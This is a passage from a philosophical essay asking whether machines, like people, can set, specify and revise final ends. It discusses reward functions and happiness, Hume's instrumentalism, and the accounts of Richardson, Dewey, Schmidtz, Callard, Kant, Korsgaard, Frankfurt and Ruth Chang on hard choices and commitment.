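Since γ can't be greater than 1, the life that declines never scores lower than the one that recovers. Many people would say that the life that recovers is happier. To make the scores match that judgment, a designer would again have to add detail to the description, so that a bad year after good ones counts as a different event from a bad year at the start.

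The other conditions raise problems that redescription doesn't obviously solve. Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but it requires her to have some view about how any two things compare. Abel and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to leave out goals that involve incomparable goods, which can't be ranked against each other, or incommensurable goods, which have no common measure. Someone torn between caring for her father and finishing her life's work may have a goal of this kind.

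Happiness could have several ingredients and still be represented by a single number. Hooker argues in *The Elements of Well-Being* that well-being has five separate elements: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. One number could still represent the well-being of a person who could always say how much friendship would make up for a given loss of knowledge, provided her preferences also met the other conditions.

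Continuity is harder to satisfy. A mother might want a pay rise but refuse to accept any chance of her child's death to get it. No odds would make that gamble as good for her as keeping her present wage and a safe child, so her preferences violate continuity. Parents drive their children to school to save half an hour, which might suggest that they don't have such preferences. Bowling and colleagues would not treat the driving as decisive, because they distinguish people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them, and a parent may drive without thinking of the risk.

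It is quite possible that no reward function captures human happiness. But the theorem concerns preferences, whoever holds them, and Bowling and colleagues apply it both to an agent with its own goal and to a designer who wants an agent to pursue hers. Designers often have preferences that violate its conditions. Suppose an engineer wants a driverless taxi to be as quick as possible while keeping its average energy use under a limit. She rejects a fast, wasteful plan in favour of a slower one that meets the limit. If she then mixes each plan with the same very thrifty plan, in the same proportion, the mixture containing the wasteful plan may meet the limit on average, and she will prefer it, which violates independence. Researchers study machines that handle such problems and machines that keep several rewards separate. If happiness doesn't reduce to one quantity, it differs from a reward,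 but some goals that people give machines differ from a reward in the same way.

### Activity, result and good news

Lastly, happiness as Aristotle understands it is an activity, whereas a reward is something a system receives after it has acted. He observes that a man might possess every virtue while asleep, and that the crowns at the Olympic Games go to those who compete, not to the strongest people in the stands. Ackrill writes that *eudaimonia* is "doing well, not the result of doing well".

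The timing is misleading, because an engineer can attach a reward to anything, including an activity. If a robot earned a point for each step of a waltz and nothing for finishing, its standard would count only the dancing. The reward would not show whether the robot danced for the sake of dancing, which depends on what it had learned to pursue. Aristotle also thinks that a just man enjoys acting justly, so putting the value in the activity is not enough for acting well in his sense.

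Reward and everyday happiness also differ in that people can get plenty of what they like and still be miserable. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) gives a formal argument for the same difference in machines. Adding 100 to every reward changes none of a learner's choices, because all its options improve equally. If happiness were reward, the learner would become much happier even though nothing about its task had changed.

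They propose that a learner is happy when things go better than it expected. At each step its happiness is

r + γ × V(after) − V(before)

where r is the reward it has just received and V is its own estimate of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. They split the result into a "payout", which is how far the reward exceeds what the learner expected, and "good news", which is how far its view of the future has improved. A passenger who gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed has received a small payout and some terrible news, so she is unhappy overall.

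One of their examples shows how the measure differs from reward. A learner can stay in one room, where it earns nothing, or move to a second room at a cost of 1 and earn 2 at every step from then on. Let γ be 0.5. The second room is really worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4, but at first the learner expects almost nothing from either room. When it moves, its happiness is about −1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = −1. After that, its happiness depends on how much it has learned about the second room:

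| Estimated value of the second room | Reward at this step | Happiness at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = 0 |

The reward stays at 2 while happiness falls to zero. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent that knows its world perfectly has zero happiness on average, because things turn out no better overall than it expected. They connect this with studies of lottery winners and accident victims, in which most people drifted back towards their usual level of happiness.

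Their test on human data did not settle whether people work this way. It used data from a phone game in which more than 18,000 players chose between sure payments and gambles and reported how happy they felt. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the players' reports, but a model that equated happiness with accumulated reward did about as well, at 0.59. The two ideas were hard to tell apart in this game because players could expect to gain very little on average, so a better-than-expected outcome was nearly the same thing as a reward.

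The formula measures something closer to a mood than to *eudaimonia*, and this is not the learner's final end. The learner is built to maximise total reward, and Daswani and Leike remark that an agent that tried to maximise its own happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner. It could make itself happy by keeping its expectations very low, but then it would have no sensible way to act. People would make a similar mistake if they thought pleasant surprises were what they ultimately wanted. A woman who has been happily married for thirty years is rarely surprised by her husband, but she would hardly swap her marriage for a series of worse ones that each exceeded her low hopes.

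### The dilemma

None of the four comparisons establishes a difference in kind, and the first creates a dilemma for anyone who defends one. If happiness is a substantive end whose content is fixed by human nature, then people have a final end they did not set, which is what the defender says about machines. If "happiness" is only a name for whatever is worth pursuing, then people have no fixed end with any content, but a designer could give a machine an equally formal end by telling it to do whatever is most worth doing.

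He might answer the first half by pointing out that people who all want happiness still choose their own careers and friends. But when a machine chooses how to serve its objective, he calls its choices sub-goals, as Popa did with the program that monitored patients. He would have to call a career a sub-goal too if it were only a means to happiness. The inclusive reading lets him avoid this conclusion, because a friendship can be both part of a happy life and a final end. Someone who makes a friend may then have gained a new final end, even though she already wanted to be happy.

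This points to his best reply, which is that the choice between a fixed content and an empty name is a false one. People start with a rough idea of living well and have to work out what it consists in. Aristotle calls his own account an outline and expects others to fill in the details over time. Philosophers call this specification, and it does more than find ways to get what someone already wants. A man who decides that living well includes looking after his brother has made his idea of a good life more definite, and he will now have to do different things to live up to it.

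Russell's robot also starts with a rough target and makes it more definite, but its owner's preferences determine whether the target is right. If human nature likewise determines what happiness is for each of us, then a person working out how to live resembles the robot, with her nature in place of the owner's preferences. Aristotle's function argument comes close to this view. The reply is stronger if human nature determines only part of the answer and the person has to settle the rest by her own judgment.

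Even then, the reply describes something that people do and doesn't prove that machines can't do it. A designer might tell a machine to live well without defining the phrase. The machine would still need some way of judging proposals about what living well involves, and presumably its training would supply one. People need a starting point too, and Aristotle says that only those with a good upbringing can profit from studying ethics. A well-raised person can later judge the upbringing itself and decide, for example, that her parents were wrong about money or honour. If a machine could do the same with its training, the reply would apply to it as well, but if it could only look for whatever its training had rewarded, "living well" would just be another name for the objective it already had.

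## Can people reason about final ends, or only about means?

On a view usually traced to David Hume, people can reason about means but not about final ends. A woman who decides that her parents were wrong about money seems to be reasoning about a final end, but on this view she can reason only about what money buys and how to earn it. Whether she cares about money depends on her feelings. If that is right, the revision claim is much weaker. People's final ends would still change, but a machine's might also change through a fault or more training, and nobody would call that setting an end.

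### Hume and the doctor

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can only compare ideas, as in arithmetic, and discover causes and effects, and that neither is enough to make anyone act. A man who knows that a bridge is about to collapse stays off it only because he wants to live. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He also argued that reason can't condemn a want, because a want is not a statement about the world and so can't be false. He accepted that we call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work, but he thought the error then lay in the judgment, not in the desire.

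Hume later gave an example. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants that, he will say illness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he has no answer, and Hume thought he didn't need one.

The modern version is instrumentalism. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the view that we can choose means more or less rationally, but our ends are neither rational nor irrational. His own account still allows thinking to change what a person wants. Something is dear to a person, roughly, if picturing it fully and correctly would please her. A man who dreams of owning a sailing boat may find, once he pictures the cold mornings and the seasickness, that the thought no longer pleases him. Thinking led him to give up the boat, but only by correcting his picture of it. If the correct picture had still pleased him, an instrumentalist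 would find no fault in his reasoning.

Aristotle seems to agree with Hume when he writes, in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, he says, does not deliberate about whether to heal, but takes that for granted and asks how to do it. But the example shows only what a doctor takes for granted while she is treating patients, and at other times she might still wonder whether to go on being a doctor.

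David Wiggins and Aurel Kolnai went further and argued that deliberation also settles what would count as achieving an end. Wiggins pointed out that the Greek phrase translated as "means" is literally "the things towards the end", which can cover an end's parts as well as its causes. Someone who wants an interesting holiday can't look for means until he has decided what would count as one. The doctor faces a more serious question of this kind when her patient is dying. Healing him might mean another operation or a month at home without pain, and she can't use surgical skill to decide which.

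Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, objects that settling the details of an end is not the same as assessing it. A man can wonder whether a maroon tie would look right without asking whether to wear a suit at all. The objection holds for ties, because changing the tie leaves the outfit much the same. But the doctor's two ideas of healing lead to opposite treatments, and in choosing between them she decides what to want for her patient. A follower of Hume could still say that she chose by feeling. To answer him, one has to explain what makes one way of specifying an end better than another.

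### Making an end more definite

Henry Richardson offered an explanation of how people can reason about final ends in a 1994 book. Garver's review of it, *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, gives the example of someone who wants to be a doctor, but the more she learns about medical training and practice, the more law school appeals to her. Richardson's method also applies to smaller changes, such as those a father might make in trying to treat his two daughters fairly.

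1. He begins with a vague end, "be fair to both of them".
2. The younger girl has trouble reading and needs a tutor, and he realises that he doesn't know what fairness requires.
3. He considers a more definite version of his end, which is to spend the same amount on each.
4. He compares this version with the other things he cares about. He wants both girls to read well, and he is sure that he doesn't owe the elder one cash for every hour her sister spends with the tutor. The version fits badly.
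5. He tries another, which is to give each girl the help she needs. It fits better, so he adopts it.

The fourth step tests for coherence. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, recommends the version that yields the best fit among all of a person's ends, and relies on trained perception of the situation to bring the relevant ends to mind. *Practical coherence* (1994), a chapter of Richardson's book, explains that the father's other commitments can support his conclusion even though his principle does not entail it. The more general commitment does not always take priority, because Richardson thinks that some of our firmest convictions are about particular cases, like the father's about the tutor.

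Coherence may seem too easy to achieve. *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality* describes someone who can't swim in a race and watch a soccer match at the same time, and so gives up one of them. An instrumentalist can recommend giving one up, but that doesn't tell the swimmer which. The father could likewise resolve his difficulty by no longer caring whether his younger daughter can read. Richardson can reply that he asks for the best fit, not just the absence of conflict, and that indifference to her reading would fit badly with nearly everything else the father values. This reply works because the father values many things. A miser who wants only money has perfectly coherent ends, and the method gives him no reason to change. So Hume could be right that reason can't judge a person's ends all at once, even if it can judge each of them in light of the others.

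According to *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), small changes in circumstances can radically alter which set of ends is most coherent, so anyone who always pursued the most coherent set might keep overturning her life. To prevent this, the paper suggests building some stability over time into the theory.

A sceptic will also suspect that the father's end never changed, because he wanted fairness all along and has only found out what it is. But both versions were compatible with "be fair", so he chose between them on the basis of his other ends, any of which he might revise next. Richardson holds that reasoning has no fixed stopping point and that the person deliberating decides when to stop.

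### Counting the cost

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought it was a mistake to value ends separately from means. He used the term *ends-in-view* for ideas of a result that guide what a person is doing now and that she revises as she learns what achieving the result requires. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he retells a comic story by Charles Lamb, in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. From then on they build houses, shut pigs in them and burn the houses down. Dewey argued that the villagers' method would not be absurd if an end had its value regardless of the means.

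An instrumentalist can explain the absurdity more simply. The villagers also want houses, and they value a house more than a dinner. To support Dewey, we need a case in which what people must give up for an end changes the end and doesn't just outweigh it.

Suppose a couple want a wedding with 200 guests. They draw up a budget, find that paying for it would take a year of overtime, and quarrel over the guest list. They settle for a lunch with 20 people. If an aunt then offered to pay for the big wedding and write the list herself, they might gladly accept, in which case they had wanted it all along and couldn't afford it. Or they might decline because planning it had convinced them that it would be a display for people they hardly knew. In that case their end has changed, since they no longer want the big wedding even if someone else pays for it.

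Even then, the sceptic can say that the couple always wanted to celebrate with people they loved and that the big wedding was a poor means to it, and he will often be right. Dewey would reply that the couple had no such definite wish before they began planning, and that they formed it by finding out what their first idea involved. This is plausible for some couples, but an instrumentalist can also treat them like the man with the boat and say that they only corrected their picture of the wedding. Of the four accounts, Dewey's is the easiest for instrumentalists to explain in their own terms.

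Dewey rejected fixed ends partly for a practical reason. Garver reports that he thought belief in ultimate ends encouraged fanaticism. That might be a good reason to keep one's ends open to revision, but it does not show that nobody pursues ends for their own sake. If Dewey's argument is about fixity, it still allows for final ends that people can change.

### Choosing something to live for

Schmidtz's mechanism starts with a wish to have ends. In his example, a teenager named Kate wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She considers her options, decides to become a surgeon and goes to medical school. In time she practises surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her wish for a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends.

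Schmidtz argues that a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. So surgery can be a final end for someone even if she chose it in order to have a career. Schmidtz may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university job, but it doesn't follow that he will stop wanting to write when he retires.

The sceptic can say that Kate chose surgery to serve an older end, her teenage wish to settle on a career. Schmidtz answers by asking what happens when the older end goes away. If Kate operates only for prestige and stops caring about prestige, she has no more reason to operate. Her wish to settle on a career is different. She fulfilled it by choosing surgery, so she no longer pursues it, but her reasons for being a surgeon remain. She may still value having a career without pursuing one.

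Schmidtz thinks that wanting a career or a spouse is part of a broader, older wish to find things to live for, and he accepts that this wish can persist in someone who has already found some. Perhaps, then, Kate loves her husband only as a way of satisfying that wish. Schmidtz asks us to imagine that her husband dies in a car accident. If her devotion were only a means to having someone to live for, it should end when it stops serving that purpose, and she should start looking for a replacement. Instead she grieves, and not just anybody could take his place. This is good evidence that people can keep an end after it stops serving the purpose they chose it for.

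Schmidtz also tries to show that the chain of reasons need not stop where Hume's did. People begin with a biological wish to survive, but the wish weakens if they have nothing to live for, so they have a reason to look for something. They find careers, spouses and causes, and then have a reason to survive for the sake of those. He compares the original wish to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind.

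Schmidtz's account departs less from Hume than it seems to. He deliberately uses only means–end reasoning, and he claims to show only that *choosing* a final end can be rational, not that the end itself is. If a pill could make Kate passionate about counting blades of grass, it would give her something to live for. Schmidtz can answer that people also want to be good at what they do and want it to be hard enough to be worth doing well, and that counting grass would satisfy neither want. But Kate didn't choose those wants. Following Harry Frankfurt, Schmidtz accepts that nobody can choose ends without already caring about something, though he adds that what she cares about at the start can change.

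These standards may not single out one career. Kate might see that her life would be very different as a jazz guitarist and still be unable to rank the two careers. Schmidtz thinks that at some point the rational thing is to pick one and hope to grow into it, whereas Ruth Chang thinks that committing to an option can create a reason for it.

### Working towards a value one can't yet see

Unlike Kate, the people who interest Agnes Callard don't quite know what they lack. *Aspiration* (2018) defines aspiration as the rational process by which we work to care about something new, and its main example is a class in music appreciation. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names two of the students Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without learning to care about music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that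 left her no better able to appreciate music. She can't say what she hopes to find in it, and she may have to bribe herself with chocolate to reach the end of a symphony.

Callard (2016) argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that familiar kinds of reason can't explain why Jane listens to music. If she listened only for the grade, she would be like Brad, and if she listened only for the music, she would already be the music lover she is trying to become. Callard therefore gives her a "proleptic", or anticipatory, reason, which partly appeals to Jane as she is now and partly reflects the person she hopes to be. Decision theory has no place for such a reason, because it starts from present preferences. Hartman explains in a review of Callard's *Aspiration* that a student like Jane might satisfy her present preferences better by taking another psychology course.

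Hartman also describes a dilemma, inspired by the philosopher Galen Strawson, that sharpens the worry about older ends. If Jane's new value follows from her old ones, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't, she acquired it by accident and not through her own doing. Callard replies that a person can partly grasp a value. Jane has heard enough in music to know that she is missing something, and her efforts help her grasp it better. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) defines self-cultivation as changing oneself to serve values one already has, and argues that not every change we make in ourselves is of that kind.

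Katsafanas accepts that people try to acquire values but doubts that they need a special kind of reason to do it. He used to hate running, although he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. He set out to enjoy running. It became easier, he noticed pleasures in it that he had missed, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and the balance among them shifted. Wolfson (2024) makes a related objection in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*. If Jane already has some acquaintance with the value of music, that can motivate her to pursue it further, and she doesn't need proleptic reasons.

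The revision claim doesn't depend on who wins this argument, since both sides agree that people deliberately come to value new things. The worry that these new values serve older ends is harder to dismiss. Katsafanas at first ran for the sake of things he already liked, so his story resembles Kate's more than Jane's. Callard's own rules exclude people who join a gym to protect their health and end up loving exercise. Wolfson wonders how many cases remain once we set aside those where the new value served an old one, and Callard's examples don't settle that. The carer who came to love her patients would not qualify either, at least at first, because she wasn't trying to love them.

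### Which step would stop a machine?

These philosophers didn't devise their mechanisms to tell people from machines. Schmidtz comes close when he contrasts people with *Homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of economic models, who never asks whether profit is worth pursuing because economists stipulated that end for him. But Schmidtz is describing a model, not what engineers could build. He also says there is no general algorithm for choosing final ends, but he thinks the same is true of means. Richardson doubts that anyone can usefully formalise practical reasoning as a separate logic. That would be a problem for a programmer writing rules by hand, but, as Dreyfus came to accept, a network that learns from examples doesn't need such rules. Any limit on machines therefore has to be inferred from the steps of each mechanism.

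Most of the father's steps look possible for a program, which could hold a vague aim, generate more definite versions and check each against its other aims. The doubtful step is the last one, where the version he judges best becomes his own standard. Russell's robot never takes that step, because its owner's preferences always determine which version is right. A different designer could let a program use each version it arrived at as a standard for judging the next, with no overriding standard. It would then revise its aims by how well they fit together, as the father does. That coherence alone wouldn't settle whether the program was *judging* one version to be better, because the answer depends on what judgment requires.

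Dewey's couple poses a difficulty for machines that add everything up using fixed values. Such a machine could calculate that the big wedding cost too much, but if the aunt paid, it would return to its original plan. The wedding itself would become less attractive only if working out the plan changed the value the machine placed on it. That is impossible if the values are fixed, but a designer could allow them to change.

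Schmidtz's mechanism is easy to imitate. Suppose a programmer writes an instruction that picks a project from a list, stores it as the standard for all later choices and then deletes itself. The program picks stamp-sorting. The sorting continues after the instruction is gone, so the program passes the test that Schmidtz applied to Kate's career. (A machine that was already maximising something might not replace its standard, but this program was not maximising anything.) Few people would say the program had found something to live for. Unlike Kate, it never felt the lack of a career, and the stamps don't matter to it. More skill at sorting would not change that, which supports premise 3. The example does not show that no machine could need anything, although Jonas believed that none could.

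A forum post, *Potential research topic vingean reflection value alignment*, connects aspiration with value learning, the attempt to train an AI to care about what people care about. The connection is the poster's, not Callard's. A value learner resembles Jane in working towards something it only partly grasps. But if its standard is already "whatever people value", as in Russell's design, then learning more about people helps it meet that standard, which Callard would call self-cultivation. To aspire, it would have to find its own standard inadequate. If Callard is right, neither a machine nor a person could do this by choosing only according to present preferences.

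If Katsafanas is right, a machine would need less to reason about final ends. To come to enjoy running, he needed several likes and dislikes and a way for practice to change them, and a learning system could have something similar. But he also ran partly in order to become someone who enjoyed running. To do the same, a system would have to want the new liking before it had it, and choose its own practice to get it. It would not be enough for training to happen to change what the system pursued.

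## What is it to set an end for oneself?

When a machine acquires a new goal through training, most people would hesitate to call that goal its own. Immanuel Kant, Christine Korsgaard and Harry Frankfurt each explain what makes an end belong to the agent who pursues it. Kant's requirements would be hard for any machine to meet, while Frankfurt's might be fairly easy.

### Ends that nobody can impose

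In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that the capacity to set oneself an end, any end whatsoever, distinguishes humanity from animality. An end, for Kant, is something that an agent has in mind and chooses to bring about because of how she thinks of it. Hunger drives a dog to the meat. A hungry woman feels the same urge, but Kant thinks it doesn't determine what she will do, and that she eats only if she makes eating her end.

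Kant concludes that nobody can force another person to have an end. A father can make his son practise the piano by threatening to take away his phone, but the boy then plays scales as a means to keeping the phone, and learning the piano is still only his father's end. Kant's book therefore deals with outward actions in the part on law, since the law can compel a debtor to pay. It discusses ends in the part on virtue, where people constrain themselves, because only the debtor can make honesty his end.

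Yet people do seem to give each other ends. With a kinder father and a charming teacher, the boy might have grown to love the piano. Kant can reply that they would have given him only a liking, and that he would still have had to make playing his end. This reply assumes that the boy is free to accept or refuse the liking, and Kant did believe in a demanding kind of free will. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he argues that if earlier events fixed all our choices, even if some of those events were thoughts, we would have only the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up.

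By this standard, a machine whose every state follows from its program and inputs is no freer than a turnspit, however clever it is, and neither is a human being as science describes one. Kant accepted this. He held that everything we can observe about people, including their choices, follows laws of nature, and that they are free only as they are in themselves, which nobody can observe. He thought we have grounds to believe in this freedom because we are aware of moral duties. His account therefore requires free will and an awareness of duty, but it gives an observer no way to check whether anyone is free. Someone who uses Kant to separate people from machines still has to explain why a machine couldn't have this hidden freedom if a human body can.

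### Stepping back from an impulse

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, starts from the more familiar fact that people can notice and question their own impulses. She thinks that an animal is conscious of the world but doesn't think about its own impulses, so it simply acts on them. Suppose the carer from the care home is tired at the end of her shift and wants to leave, but a frightened man calls out to her. The carer can notice that she wants to leave and ask whether that is a reason to leave. Korsgaard calls this *reflective distance*. The carer can't answer the question by considering how strongly she wants to leave.

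On Korsgaard's account, the carer answers this question by consulting a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as mother, teacher or church member. If the carer thinks of herself as someone who looks after this man, leaving him would betray who she is, so she stays. His comfort is her own end because it follows from a description of herself that she endorses. The shopkeepers' daughter could make her parents' plan her own by reflecting on it and endorsing it.

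Korsgaard doesn't think that setting an end requires freedom from causes. In an earlier essay, "Morality as Freedom", she imagines that a device in your brain programs everything you will think and do today. Knowing about the device wouldn't help you decide how to spend the afternoon, because you would still have to consider your options and choose one. Consciousness is necessary on her account but not sufficient, since she thinks animals have it. The agent must also be conscious of its own impulses.

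A machine might have part of this structure. An engineer could write a program that represents its own strongest inclination, holds it back, and checks it against a stored description of its role before acting. It's less clear that the program would *value* itself under that description. If the carer betrayed her patient, she would feel she had lost something of herself, whereas the program might only record a mismatch. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) draws on a later statement of Korsgaard's view to raise a general form of this difficulty in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. Engineers build systems of causes and effects, and it isn't clear what it would take for such a system to respond to reasons. Brains are also systems of causes and effects, so the difficulty isn't unique to machines.

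### Wanting a desire to win

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. Both crave the drug and also want to stay off it. One wants to act on the second desire and feels defeated when he doesn't. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

The unwilling addict has a *second-order volition*, which the wanton lacks. This is a desire that a particular desire should move him to act, and it takes more than wanting to have a desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, without wanting it to make him take any drugs. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stay clean to determine what he does, so staying clean is his own end even on the days when he fails.

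Frankfurt's addict doesn't need free will to have this end, because his trouble is that he lacks the will he wants. Frankfurt also says that someone can want a thing without feeling anything at the thought of it, and without knowing that he wants it. He allows that members of other species could be persons, and nothing in his definition excludes a machine, provided that a machine can have desires at all. A designer might give it several competing goals and a further process that favours one of them and works to make the machine act on it.

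Such a machine would be fairly easy to build, so Frankfurt may be asking for too little. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it isn't clear why it should count as what the addict really wants when the craving doesn't. Fleig-Goldstein, following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, argues similarly that someone may be disposed to become a person who scrolls through social media all day without thinking she ought to, and that adding further levels of disposition wouldn't change that. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with one of his desires, which he later explained as being satisfied with it and having no urge to change. But a person can be satisfied with a desire without having judged it worth acting on.

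### When reasons run out

The carer could answer her question because her practical identity supported one answer. Schmidtz's teenager Kate had no such guide if she was torn between surgery and jazz guitar. Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, discusses this kind of case in *Hard Choices* (2017), where someone is choosing between a career in law, which offers financial security, and one in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement.

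Suppose a student, Maya, has thought about both careers at length and judges that neither would be better for her. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good. But now the law firm offers her another £2,000 a year. The new law job is better than the old one, so if the two careers were equally good, the raise ought to decide the matter:

- Say that law and philosophy are each worth 70 to her.
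- Law with the raise is better than law without it, so it is worth more than 70.
- Law with the raise is therefore better than philosophy.

Yet Maya may reasonably still think that neither career is better, because £2,000 a year is not enough to settle whether to be a philosopher. In that case the careers weren't equally good to begin with, and changing the 70 to another number wouldn't help. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. She concludes that the careers are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Unlike equality, parity isn't transitive. Law with the raise is on a par with philosophy, and philosophy is on a par with law, but law with the raise is better than law.

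Maya's choice might be hard only because one career is better and she doesn't know which. Chang uses a choice between desserts to show that not every hard choice comes from ignorance. Someone who has tasted both lemon sorbet and apple pie is as well placed as anyone to say which tastes better to her, yet she may judge that neither does, and adding whipped cream to the pie may not change her mind. The example is less convincing about careers, because Maya can't judge how thirty years in a law firm would turn out as reliably as she can judge a taste. Chang answers that people can be certain enough for practical purposes without knowing everything.

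The difficulty of choosing between the careers doesn't have to mean that they can't be compared. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2022) defends Chang on this point with one of her own examples. It is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. So we can compare sculptors with composers, and something else must make the question about Mozart hard. Similarly, a good post in philosophy is clearly better for Maya than a miserable one in law.

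Other philosophers think that it's indeterminate which option is better, as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang replies that it would then be fine to flip a coin, but that nobody should choose a career that way. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees about the most serious choices but sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. An argument about setting ends requires only that a person's reasons sometimes don't determine which end she should adopt, and Maya's case makes that plausible whether or not parity is a distinct relation.

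### Creating a reason

Some of Maya's reasons, such as the fact that philosophy would be exciting, hold whatever she decides. Chang calls these *given* reasons. When the given reasons are on a par, Chang thinks that Maya can create a new reason by putting her will behind some feature of an option. If she commits herself to intellectual excitement, the fact that philosophy would be exciting gives her two reasons to choose it, one because excitement is good and another because she has committed herself to it. The second is a *will-based* reason, and with it she may have most reason overall to become a philosopher. A friend in the same position could commit to security and so have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither would be making a mistake.

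Unlike a promise, a commitment of this sort needs no second person, and Chang thinks that its force comes from Maya's will alone. If Maya promised her sister that she would study philosophy, her sister would have to accept the promise, and it would count because of a general principle that people should keep their promises. A commitment also doesn't bind Maya. In Chang's example, you can commit to building a life with George, until now only a casual fling, and undo the commitment a moment later if you can no longer stand behind it.

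Maya doesn't have to commit to anything. She could go into law because it is the easiest path, or because it would please her parents. Chang calls this *drifting* and considers it rational, since the given reasons don't count against it. But a drifter hasn't made it true that law is the best career for her. Chang thinks each commitment helps settle what a person has most reason to do from then on, and so makes her the particular rational agent she is.

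If Chang is right, people set ends in a stronger sense than in most of the earlier examples. Richardson's father chose a more definite version of fairness because it fitted his other ends, and Kate chose surgery to satisfy a wish for a career. Maya's existing ends left the two careers on a par, so her commitment doesn't follow from them. She also makes the commitment herself, whereas the man who fell in love may only have found that his ends had changed.

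### Reasons from nothing

Before Maya committed herself, she had no more reason to choose philosophy than law. She learned nothing new about either career, and neither career changed. It seems strange that she could create a reason just by willing one. It also seems worrying, since a person who can create reasons at will might justify anything.

Chang has a good answer to the worry that people could justify anything by committing to it. A commitment can affect what a person should do only within the limits set by her given reasons, so committing to murder cannot justify it. She argues that Kantians such as Korsgaard have more trouble with this worry, because they make the will the only source of practical reasons and then have to restrain it somehow. Laitinen and Sahlgren object that Chang's limit is too tight, because people also commit themselves when one option is plainly better, just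 as a committee can vote for something that everyone already had good reason to do.

It is harder to dispel the strangeness of the idea that people can create reasons by committing to something. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare commitments to promises, and there is nothing mysterious about a man acquiring a duty to drive his friend to the airport by saying that he will. But Chang can't rely on this comparison, because on her view a promise only triggers a principle that was there already. She prefers to compare commitment with stipulating what a word means. Just as people who stipulate a meaning presuppose that they can give the word one, people who commit presuppose that they can create reasons. But people who cast spells also presuppose that spells can work, so the presupposition doesn't show that commitments can create reasons.

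Chang also argues that if all our reasons came from outside us, being rational would mean discovering and obeying them, and we would be slaves to our reasons. That may explain why we would like to have the power she describes, but it isn't evidence that we have it. A sceptic can explain Maya's commitment more simply. After deciding on philosophy, she reads more of it, makes friends who care about it and comes to think of herself as a philosopher, all of which give her ordinary reasons to continue. Chang denies that beliefs, desires, plans and the like can account for commitment. If she is right, a machine would need a will to set an end as Maya does, whereas on the sceptic's account it would need only to choose a path and change itself accordingly.

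### Committing on someone else's behalf

Chang says that machines don't have this power. In a February 2025 talk at Oxford, summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argued that AI designers mistakenly assume one option must be better than another, worse or equal, so a machine forces an answer where a person would face a hard choice. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* proposes building machines that recognise hard choices, and in the talk she said that people must then make the decision themselves. According to Cheng, she described the ability to settle such choices by commitment as central to human agency and, in his words, "something that machines can never replicate". She expressed a similar view in *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*. She said that machines can't exercise the power for us, however sophisticated they are,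 and that although we may drift instead, "that would be a shame".

According to Cheng, a person must actually commit because a machine might predict how she would commit, but if she doesn't then do so, its values will diverge from hers. Suppose a careers app correctly predicts that Maya would commit to intellectual excitement if she had to decide, and enrols her on a philosophy course before she does. Because she hasn't committed to excitement, law is still as good a choice for her as philosophy. When she later has to choose between an exciting post and a secure one, the app will wrongly rank the exciting post first.

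Neither the app nor Maya's mother can commit on Maya's behalf. In the *Cherwell* interview, Chang compares a machine that ranks our options to well-meaning parents who have decided that their child will be a doctor. Parents can commit themselves, but they can't commit for their child. So the need for an actual commitment prevents any agent, human or machine, from committing for another, but it leaves open whether a machine could commit *itself* to something. To exclude that, Chang has to show that machines lack the rational agency from which she thinks the power to commit comes.

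The philosopher Bryce Goodman, whose work Chang draws on, makes a more technical argument. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) points out that machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces a system's success to a single number. One number can only be greater than another, smaller or equal, so two scores can't be on a par. Goodman concludes that AI can't resolve hard choices, and that when several conceptions of fairness are on a par, for example, only people can commit to one. But a system scored by one number in training needn't compare its own options on a single scale afterwards, and even a simple program can report that neither of two options is better.

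### A jury of reward functions

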